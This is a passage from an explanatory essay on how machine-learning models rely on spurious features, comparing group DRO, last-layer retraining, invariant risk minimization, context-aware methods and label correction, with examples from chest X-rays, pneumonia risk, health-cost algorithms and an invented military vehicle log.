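The table gives worst-group accuracy from their comparison. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the spurious features.

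| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The improvement again cost some average accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

### Whether the network learns the core feature anyway

If changing only the final layer repairs the predictions, the earlier layers must already have computed the core feature, and the old final layer must have given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the bird perfectly. The network could recognize the birds, but the backgrounds often made its predictions wrong. It got only 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images, but 94% when the backgrounds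 were replaced with plain gray, nearly as good as the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds.

This network was pretrained on ImageNet, so its bird features may have come from there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from random weights, on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it and scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their internal features could still identify the harder picture accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the top digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the training images, the classifier could identify cars and trucks too.

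These results are compatible with the earlier finding that randomizing complex features can leave a network's predictions unchanged, because a network can represent a feature without using it. They also fit LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof. How much the final layer can repair seems to depend on how common the exceptions are and how hard the core feature is.

Even a large pretrained network may lack some of what the task needs. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the network's last layer on images stripped of their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training an entire network on those images gave 81.4%.

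Later work has narrowed the claim in the paper's title. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on medical data and concludes that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining a network's last layer on new data seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Their experiments didn't support their first guess, that retraining helped because the network hadn't already fitted the new data. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples, from 1:20 to 1:1, in both the training data and the data for the last layer. Retraining helped substantially only when the last-layer data were better balanced than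 the training data, and it then worked about as well as ordinary training on data with the same balance. The earlier methods had succeeded because they indirectly introduced balance.

So the benefit comes from the balanced data, and retraining only the last layer requires relatively little of it. This is still useful to a hospital that can afford to label a few hundred images but not a hundred thousand, as long as the hospital knows what to balance the data on.

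### When invariant risk minimization fails

IRM was supposed to avoid that requirement, but theorists soon found serious problems with it. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data with some stable features and dₑ features whose link with the label varies. When the observed data are a linear mixture of these, IRM finds the right predictor if it has more than dₑ training environments. With dₑ or fewer, its solution uses unstable features, and a predictor that uses *only* unstable features can have a lower training loss than the best stable one. If each hospital is a training environment, a medical imaging project probably has far fewer environments than its images have unstable features.

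"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for nonlinear data, a predictor can almost satisfy IRM's objective and match the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations reverse in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

The existence of a bad solution doesn't mean training will find it, and two environments were enough in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments even though their theorem required many. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure in almost the same problem as the colored digits. In their version, the digit is right 90% of the time, and the color is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The ideal IRM predictor ignores color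 and has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. The practical version instead selects a predictor that passes the scaling test in both environments but relies on color more than the predictor from ordinary training does. When the color is right only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here and differ only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues also proved that this kind of failure can persist with infinitely many training environments.

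This example doesn't count against the ideal form of IRM, because the fault lies in replacing the full condition with a test of scaling. But even the ideal form doesn't stop a network from using the hospital as a proxy in the X-ray case. Suppose a network recognizes the hospital and adjusts its predictions to that hospital's pneumonia rate. Its predictions are then well calibrated at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the same classifier is the best for both, so it satisfies IRM's condition. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument that IRM can beat ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially. The X-ray environments barely overlap, because the images reveal their hospital more than 99.9% of the time.

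Results on realistic data were also discouraging. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier benchmark tests had found no significant advantage for IRM and similar methods over ordinary training. They investigated why, focusing mostly on methods that try to make the network represent data from different sources similarly. On colored digits, most of these methods succeeded for the training sources but not for new ones. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the methods made the representations of images from new hospitals more like those from the training hospitals but lost information needed for the diagnosis. Galstyan and colleagues suggested keeping a rich set of features and working on the classifier instead, as last-layer retraining does.

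### Naming the spurious feature in advance

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to know what the model is likely to misuse. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues learned only afterward, by looking through images, that two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with inverted colors.

The usual reply is that a model's errors can reveal the groups. A network that relies on backgrounds tends to misclassify waterbirds on land, so a second round of training can give more weight to the examples the first network did poorly on. One such method, automatic feature reweighting, retrains the last layer with each example weighted in proportion to e^(−γp), where *p* is the probability the first network gave to the correct label and γ controls how strongly errors count. Another, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels for the training data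 and reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) provides some theoretical support for this by analyzing how simplicity bias affects the loss on individual examples. The spurious feature raises or lowers an example's loss, however strong the core feature is. A high loss early in training is therefore a reasonable sign that an example is an exception.

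The reply only partly works. Just Train Twice still used group labels to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all such methods do. The exceptions also have to be in the training data and correctly labeled. If observers had marked every Soviet-pattern vehicle in the mixed sector as hostile, the model would have had a low loss on the friendly ones, and they would have looked like ordinary examples. If a partner nation brings in its T-72s after training, the training data won't contain those exceptions at all.

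Another possibility is to adjust ordinary training without using groups. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger gradient descent steps make networks more robust to spurious features. This is somewhat surprising, because Ye and colleagues had associated large steps with learning simple patterns. The study concentrates on tasks where only the core feature predicts the training label perfectly. Li's minimal model covers the harder case, where the shortcut predicts the training label better than the core feature does.

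### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

A designer who correctly identifies one spurious feature may have missed others. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested vision models on images with several shortcuts at once, including a set of car pictures with precisely controlled spurious cues. Methods designed to combat shortcuts often reduced reliance on one but increased it on another. Large pretrained models also struggled. The researchers proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which they report reduces reliance on several shortcuts together without increasing it on others.

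A likely reason is that a model relies less on one shortcut when another is available. *MiMu* (2025) describes image classifiers that relied heavily on backgrounds and only slightly on watermarks. When the training images contained both, the classifiers relied less on the background than when it was the only shortcut. Removing the watermark would presumably make them rely more on the background again.

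*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a much harsher test. The researchers added four shortcuts to small photographs, each of which predicted the label better than the object did, and trained a network from random weights. When all four shortcuts contradicted the object, the network followed the shortcuts every time. The researchers then trained against every selection of the four. In 13 of the 16 selections, worst-group accuracy stayed at the floor. Among the selections that left out at least one shortcut, only the one that left out just the weakest helped noticeably, and it raised worst-group accuracy to only 22.1%.

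This experiment is artificial, and real shortcuts may not all be stronger than the core feature, but it shows how an audit can miss shortcuts. Before any correction, changing a single shortcut usually left accuracy at 93% or more because the other three outweighed it. An auditor who tested them one at a time could have concluded that the network used none of them. The X-rays pose a similar difficulty because dozens of regions in the same image can identify the hospital.

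### When the input contains no core feature

All of these methods shift a model's reliance from one feature to another, so they work only if the input contains a better feature. An X-ray usually contains one, but a photograph of a T-72 may not.

In the invented army log, the only input is "Soviet pattern", which is the same for every vehicle. Suppose a designer applies group DRO, with hostile and non-hostile vehicles as the two groups. A model that calls vehicles hostile at random with probability *p* correctly classifies a fraction *p* of the hostile vehicles and 1 − *p* of the others. Its worst-group accuracy is highest at *p* = 0.5, which is a coin toss. Last-layer retraining on balanced data also produces a coin toss. IRM, with the sectors as environments, would exclude the vehicle's design because its link with hostility differs between sectors, even though the design is useful to anyone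 who knows the sector.

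## Second view: keep the proxy and supply the context

Excluding the vehicle's design would deprive the army of its best evidence in most sectors. On the second view, the model should keep using the design and learn in which sectors that evidence is reliable.

Adding context can also provide the stability that invariance methods look for. The link between "Soviet pattern" and "hostile" changes from sector to sector, but in the log, 98% of Soviet-pattern sightings in ordinary sectors are hostile, however many sightings come from the mixed sector. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) give the example of smoking, which doesn't always cause cancer but has a more stable relationship with it once diet, genetic predisposition and the number of cigarettes are included.

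### Three rules for the vehicle log

Suppose the army's drones also have software that reads vehicle markings and correctly identifies a vehicle's side 85% of the time in every sector. An invariance method would choose the markings, since they are equally reliable everywhere. The table compares that choice with two others on the invented log of 10,000 sightings.

| Rule | Errors, ordinary sectors | Errors, mixed sector | All errors |
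|---|---|---|---|
| Origin everywhere | 190 | 300 | 490 |
| Markings everywhere | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Origin in ordinary sectors, markings in the mixed one | 190 | 75 | 265 |

Using markings everywhere removes three quarters of the errors in the mixed sector but triples the total number of errors. Switching between the two features makes as few errors in each sector as the better feature does there. If the software is equally accurate on hostile and other vehicles, no rule using the same information makes fewer errors on average. In an ordinary sector, a vehicle whose markings look friendly is still hostile about 90% of the time, because almost every vehicle there is hostile. In the mixed sector, such a vehicle is hostile about 11% of the time.

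A short proof in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives the general condition for context to help. Let L be 1 when a fixed rule is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let η_Z be the rule's error rate given the original inputs Z, and η_ZR its error rate given those inputs and the context R. Then

E[(L − η_Z)²] − E[(L − η_ZR)²] = E[(η_ZR − η_Z)²].

The left side is the improvement in predicting when the rule will fail. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the error rate varies with the context. The origin rule is wrong 4.9% of the time overall, but 2% in ordinary sectors and 60% in the mixed one. Knowing the sector reduces the squared error of these predictions from 0.047 to 0.031. The proof assumes that the error rates are known, but a real model has to estimate them, which causes most of the difficulties with the second view.

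### Primary and contextual features

Machine-learning researchers were working on this in the 1990s. In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney divides features into three kinds. A *primary* feature is informative about the label on its own, a *contextual* feature only in combination with others, and an *irrelevant* feature never. For a program that recognizes spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair color is irrelevant.

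Let α be the smallest number of other features that must be known before a feature changes the probability of some label. A primary feature has α = 0 and a contextual feature has α > 0. For an irrelevant feature, α is undefined because the feature doesn't change the probability of any label, whatever other features are known. In Turney's example, the label is 1 half the time. When the primary feature equals 1, the probability that the label is 1 falls to 0.44, so the best guess is 0. If the contextual feature also equals 1, the probability rises to 0.53 and the best guess becomes 1. Knowing the contextual feature alone leaves the probability at 0.5.

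Under these strict definitions, both useful features in the XOR problem are contextual. In the army log, the sector is a primary feature, because knowing it changes the probability of hostility before anyone looks at a vehicle. Turney hoped software could find contextual features automatically, but had no results to report. Finding them is hard because random noise makes every feature look slightly primary in a finite sample, and there are too many combinations of features to check.

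A companion review, *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, collects five ways to use context once someone has identified it. Suppose a clinic uses an oral thermometer to find sick people, but some patients have just exercised, which also raises their temperature. The clinic could:

- subtract the usual temperature for rested or exercised people;
- give the classifier the exercise record as another input;
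- use a separate classifier for each condition;
- classify by temperature first and then adjust the result;
- give temperature less weight after exercise.

The switching rule for vehicles is an extreme form of the last of these methods, with weights of zero and one. Turney reports that combining three of them raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 56% to 66% on vowels and from 71% to 84% on the prognosis of hepatitis patients.

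### Contexts that nobody recorded

People tend to take context for granted and leave it out of their data. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied learning when the context is hidden and can change without notice. One of their examples is "mild weather", which means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa.

Their FLORA programs learn from a window of recent examples, on the assumption that these share a context. FLORA2 treats low and falling accuracy, or a sudden increase in the complexity of its rules, as a sign that the context has changed. It then discards the oldest 20% of the window. FLORA3 also stores rules that worked in the past and, when the context seems to change, checks whether any of them fits the recent examples.

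Widmer and Kubat tested both programs on descriptions of blocks, changing the correct rule every 40 examples and cycling through three rules three times. FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2 once the old rules began to return. But it did worse when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old rule by mistake.

FLORA receives the correct answer immediately after each prediction. This is reasonable for a weather forecast, which people can check the next day, but a drone operator might not find out whose tank it was until much later, if at all.

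### Contextual reliability

Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, apply the idea to neural networks. Their main example is an autonomous car that can see how fast the car in the next lane is moving. The autonomous car shouldn't follow the other car through a red light. If the other car slows to turn left, an autonomous car going straight shouldn't slow too, since the car behind might hit it. But if the other car brakes at a crosswalk, that may be the only evidence of a pedestrian the autonomous car can't see.

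Ghosal and colleagues extend the objective of group DRO from the worst group to the worst combination of group and context:

minimize max_{k,c} E_{(x,y)∼P_{k,c}}[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] over the model's weights θ,

where P_{k,c} is the distribution of examples from group *k* in context *c*.

Invariance methods use the same features in every context, so the car would either ignore its neighbor at crosswalks or imitate it when it turns left. If each feature matters in some context, an invariance method excludes nothing and amounts to ordinary training. Group DRO without context labels combines all the contexts within a group, so good results in a common context can hide bad ones in a rare context.

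Context labels may not be enough either. Ghosal and colleagues analyze a problem in which one feature is equally reliable in two contexts. A second feature predicts the label better than the first in the common context but tends to predict the wrong label in the rare one, and a third feature indicates the context. A linear model has to give the second feature the same weight in both contexts, so training for the worst context gives it no weight. A model trained the ordinary way relies on it heavily and does worse than chance in the rare context if that context is rare enough. Training a separate classifier for each context works best with unlimited data, but with finite data the classifier for the rare context has few examples to learn from.

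A more flexible network could represent the right rule but might not learn it. To learn when a feature is useful, the network must first distinguish the contexts. Unless someone labels the contexts, the only evidence that they differ is that the feature is useful in one and not in the other.

Their method, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), separates the two problems. People mark which features the model should use in a small share of the training examples. One model learns to predict these annotations from the input. A second model learns the task, with the features it should not use deleted or replaced by noise. For examples that nobody annotated, including those the model sees in use, the first model's predictions determine which features to remove.

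Annotators often find it easier to say which features matter in a scene than to divide a whole dataset into contexts. For example, a driver can tell that the neighboring car matters at a particular crosswalk without listing every kind of traffic situation.

### Tests on birds, a hill and traffic

Ghosal and colleagues first modified Waterbirds by blurring and cropping 5% of the birds, so that the background became useful in those images. Ordinary training got 67% of the worst group right. Group DRO got only 60%, although it had greatly improved on ordinary training in the original Waterbirds. Adding context labels for every training image raised this to 73%. ENP reached about the same accuracy, 72.8%, with annotations on only 10% of the images.

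The gain was larger in a control problem, where a model learned to drive a simulated car up a hill by imitating an expert. Access to the expert's previous action usually makes such a model worse, because the model learns to repeat that action. The researchers added noise to the car's velocity on part of the track, where the previous action then became useful for working out which way the car was heading. ENP earned an average reward of −139.5, compared with −170.4 for a model that never had the previous action and −194 for one that always had it.

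The third test used driving data from Waymo, an autonomous-vehicle company. The task was to predict a vehicle's path, and the features were the other road users. For part of the data, people had marked which road users were irrelevant to the driver. A model trained on 20% of these annotations predicted them correctly 84.9% of the time.

The researchers then removed the irrelevant road users from the test scenes. The average distance between the actual path and the closest predicted one was 0.817 for the standard model and 0.774 for ENP, about 5% lower. A model that used only the human annotations scored 0.801. These results are evidence that ENP can ignore irrelevant cars, but weaker evidence that it would use a braking neighbor at a crosswalk, because the researchers didn't test crosswalks separately.

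In all three tests, the input contained some sign of the context, such as a crosswalk or a blurred bird. A photograph of a T-72, however, doesn't show which army has moved into the sector. Ghosal and colleagues also didn't try to handle contexts that were absent from training.

### Unlabeled examples as context

Several inputs together may reveal a context that no single input does. A reader who has trouble with one handwritten letter can look at other letters by the same person, even without being told what they are. Gupta and colleagues use this idea in a method called in-context risk minimization (ICRM).

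In each training step, ICRM draws a sequence of examples from one environment, such as one writer. The model predicts each label from the current input and all the earlier inputs, but not from the earlier labels. When the model is in use, inputs arrive one at a time from a new environment, and the earlier ones serve as context. The model adapts to this context without changing its weights, much as a language model adapts its answer to the text before a question.

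Gupta and colleagues proved that, without context, an ideal version of this model predicts like a model trained in the ordinary way. As the context grows, its loss approaches that of a model given the environment's identity, provided the inputs contain enough information to determine it. Their guarantee for new environments holds only for a restricted class of data and only when those environments are sufficiently similar to the training ones.

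The table gives average accuracy in new environments.

| Test | Ordinary training | ICRM, no earlier images | ICRM, 100 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters by new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Digits at new angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Photographs with new kinds of damage | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

Context clearly helped with handwriting, where most of the gain came from the first 25 images. For the worst writer, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 70.6%. The largest improvement over ordinary training was on tissue images, but it came without any context from the new hospital, and adding some lowered accuracy slightly. Gupta and colleagues attribute this improvement to better image features learned during training.

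Another experiment supports this distinction. The researchers trained the model on sequences that mixed images from different environments, so the earlier images no longer identified a writer or hospital. Accuracy with 100 earlier images fell from 87.8% to 80.9% on handwriting but stayed almost the same on tissue images and damaged photographs.

A stream of drone images could help in a similar way if it showed Boxers moving alongside the T-72s. But unlabeled images may not reveal a change of side. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model could use the context to pick up a harmful spurious correlation that is strong in the new environment.

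### Learning when to drop a proxy

Supplying context doesn't require a model to relearn everything for each place. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, adapt only the choice of features. In their main example, an outcome Y depends on one cause that the model can observe, C₂, and one that it can't, C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

X is a proxy for the missing cause of Y, though it doesn't cause Y itself. Suppose every variable on the right has variance 1 in training. The model's mean squared error is then 2 using C₂ alone and 1.5 using both C₂ and X. The proxy keeps helping as long as the variance of its noise stays below 3. Dropping a feature as soon as it becomes less reliable can therefore increase errors.

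Zuo and Wang train one predictor for each set of features, using data from all the training environments. They then train a selector to choose among these predictors using summaries of the inputs, such as their averages, spread and correlations. In a new environment, the selector needs a batch of inputs but no labels.

They tested this on two years of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and using four weather measurements as features. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 35.08, and the selector had 33.78. No set of weather features had the same link with rentals every day, so a strict invariance method made the same prediction whatever the weather and had an error of 47.44. A model that could also change the weight of each feature from day to day had an error of 30.37. On census data about income, where the environments were US states and Puerto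 Rico, both adaptive methods improved on ordinary regression by less than 1%.

Sometimes knowing which environments are alike is enough. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, consider cases such as language, where the same expression can have different connotations in different communities. In their simplest example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + noise in some environments and x₁ − x₂ + noise in the others. IRM applied across all environments keeps only x₁. Applying it separately to each type also keeps x₂, which halves the mean squared error if the two features and the noise have equal variance. Without outside information, the effort needed to find the right division grows exponentially with the number of environments.

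### Adapting a model during use

*Test-time adaptation* also uses unlabeled data from deployment, but it usually updates part of the model as it runs instead of treating earlier inputs as context. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method's average accuracy was higher than the next-best method's by 4.54% on colored digits and 1.37% on Waterbirds, so adaptation can help when a spurious feature is the problem.

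Much of this research addresses a different problem from the one at Hohenfels. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the most widely studied changes are image corruptions, different sensors and different visual styles. Adapting to these might help a model recognize a T-72 through a thermal camera, but wouldn't show whose tank it was. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which compared methods for a model that matches images with text, found that no method was best for every kind of change. Methods that adjusted the network's normalization layers did much better on corrupted images than on other changes.

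Adapting without labels can also strengthen a mistake. TENT, one of the methods that Gupta and colleagues compared with ICRM, adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident. Its accuracy on damaged photographs fell from 31.7% to about 2% after it adapted to new images. If a model already classified friendly T-72s as hostile, greater confidence would reinforce the error. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) identifies this vulnerability in unsupervised adaptation generally and proposes asking for occasional labels, with a method for deciding when to use a limited labeling budget.

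### Missing and unfamiliar contexts

All of these methods need some evidence of the context. Marty and colleagues explain that if the input doesn't contain it, a predictor that uses the proxy can only average over the environments in its training data. The origin rule does this with its overall figure of 95.1% hostile. If the input does identify the environment, using that information gives the most accurate predictions but requires a more complex model than relying on stable features alone. By their account, a network is likely to learn that model only with enough data.

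The training data must also include environments where the proxy fails, because Zuo and Wang's selector can't learn when to drop a feature that worked in every training environment. Similarly, the pneumonia classifier could reasonably use each hospital's pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH, but it had no rate for the hospitals in Indiana.

An unfamiliar context can do more damage than a missing one. In one version of the income experiment, Zuo and Wang gave the fully adaptive model a fixed statistical summary of each state. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, and the model's mean squared error there was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression and 0.89 for the feature selector. In this experiment, the selector adjusted how much one shared model used each feature, rather than choosing among separate predictors. It was safer because it could only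 shrink the shared model's weights, while the fully adaptive model extrapolated its own weights. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) similarly proposes using the context-aware model in familiar conditions and switching to an invariant one elsewhere.

### Wrong context

The context signal can be wrong even in familiar conditions. In the example from Choraria and colleagues, using the rule for the wrong type of environment gives 2.5 times the mean squared error of ignoring the unstable feature.

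Language models are vulnerable to false context because they can take context directly from text. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), researchers gave a model questions along with passages containing altered answers. On subjects where the model had strong prior knowledge, it soon rejected the passage as the alterations grew. Where it had little or none, it agreed with the passage more than 70% of the time, even after extreme alterations. A model is unlikely to have learned from training which unit is in a sector today, so it would have little basis for rejecting a false report.

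*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that models trained with more worked examples in each input relied more on those examples in some tasks. When the examples conflicted with the correct rule, accuracy on operations with bits and text strings fell toward chance. This did not happen in a simple arithmetic task.

In the army log, suppose the signal that identifies the sector for the model is wrong a fraction *q* of the time, in ordinary and mixed sectors alike. The switching rule then makes 265 + 1,460*q* errors, which exceeds the origin rule's 490 when *q* is above about 15%. ENP's feature predictor on the Waymo data was wrong 15.1% of the time, and a sector signal with that error rate would leave about 485 errors. That is almost the same total as for origin alone, but about 249 friendly or neutral vehicles would be marked as hostile instead of 490, and about 236 enemy vehicles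 would be missed instead of none.

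## Third view: correct the target and the decision

On the third view, the mistake is often to treat the model's label as the category the decision depends on, even though the model may predict that label correctly. People who would drop the proxy or supply the context usually take the label for granted.

Changing the features cannot fix this fault. Let Y be the recorded label and T the target category, each either 0 or 1. A well-calibrated model with inputs X predicts P(Y = 1 | X), while the decision needs P(T = 1 | X). Averaged over all cases, the second probability minus the first is P(T = 1) − P(Y = 1), whatever X contains. Dropping a feature or adding context can shift the error between cases but cannot change its average.

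One version of the invented army log has this problem, because observers marked every Soviet-pattern vehicle in the mixed sector as hostile. A calibrated model trained on those labels predicts that all of these vehicles are hostile. Neither software that reads vehicle markings nor training for worst-group accuracy would help, because the model's predictions already match the recorded labels for these vehicles.

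### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. But another program learned readable rules, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

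The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. That care was so effective that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. A hospital that used the model for admissions could have sent these patients home because the model predicted low risk, leaving them without the care that had kept their risk low.

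Some invented numbers show the size of the possible error. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 40 go home, where 30% die. The total is 48 + 12 = 60 deaths, or 6%, and a model that predicts 6% is correct about patients who receive the usual care. The admission decision depends on a different quantity:

P(death | sent home) − P(death | admitted) = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

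If the hospital sent all 1,000 patients home and the 30% rate applied to them, 300 would die instead of 60. The true number would probably be higher, because doctors tend to send home those who seem least ill.

Invariance methods do not help here. If every hospital treats asthma aggressively, the link between asthma and survival is stable across hospitals, and a method that selects stable links will keep it. Giving the model context is more promising, because it could take the treatment as an input and predict the risk under each option. In the example, though, it would have only 40 untreated patients to learn from, and they would not be typical.

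Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a network, and each has a drawback. Training without asthmatic patients leaves the model with no evidence about them. If the asthma feature is removed, the model predicts their risk from other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which might carry the same pattern. Recording every asthmatic patient as a death, to reflect the care they needed, changes the target crudely because the label then mixes deaths with intensive treatment.

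The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, but they decided against using the networks because they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive care. The researchers used logistic regression instead, because anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained a model that adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect every score. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive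 care explained these patterns too, but they hadn't confirmed it.

Measuring AUC could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

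### Cost as a measure of need

In the pneumonia project, death was the right outcome to predict, but the data recorded it under the wrong conditions for the decision. A label can also measure something other than the outcome that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs.

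The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

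The algorithm predicted cost accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because of the gap, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of Black patients.

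The algorithm did not use race as an input, so its designers had already dropped the feature most people would have worried about. A check for errors by race would also have found little wrong if it compared the predictions with cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

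| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients would do best with the cost label, so choosing a label means deciding what the program is for.

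The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the patients, the inputs and the training method the same.

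Doctors had corrected only a little of the bias themselves. They could consider patients for the program if their scores were above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the ones with the worst predicted health had been chosen instead.

### Hostility and the law of armed conflict

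The label "hostile" has the same weakness. An army can apply it correctly to every vehicle in a log and still have the wrong category for deciding whether to fire, because the law of armed conflict doesn't define a target by its appearance, or solely by the side it belongs to.

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows armed forces to attack an object only if it is a *military objective*. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

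The definition is also customary law, so it binds even states that never ratified the Protocol, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*. A war crimes tribunal called the definition widely accepted in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces. In 2016 remarks quoted in CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, included it among the targeting rules that the United States regards as customary.

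A photograph of a T-72 is good evidence about the object's nature, since a tank has few civilian uses, but it is poor evidence about the second condition. Destroying an ally's tank offers no advantage, and destroying an abandoned wreck probably doesn't either. The label "hostile" can also miss military objectives. A civilian building can become one when enemy troops use it as a command post and stop being one when they leave, so no fixed label on a picture of the building can stay correct throughout.

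The law here is meant to protect civilian objects, so it wouldn't by itself have prevented the mistakes about Czech tanks at Hohenfels. But it requires the same kind of information the soldiers there lacked.

### Warnings about proxies in targeting

Since 2025, humanitarian organizations and researchers have applied this reasoning to military AI. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give examples of proxies that could mislead a system for identifying targets. Its designers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them. The system might classify any group of armed men as a target, even though some are hunting or celebrating, or mistake a religious gathering for a temporary command center.

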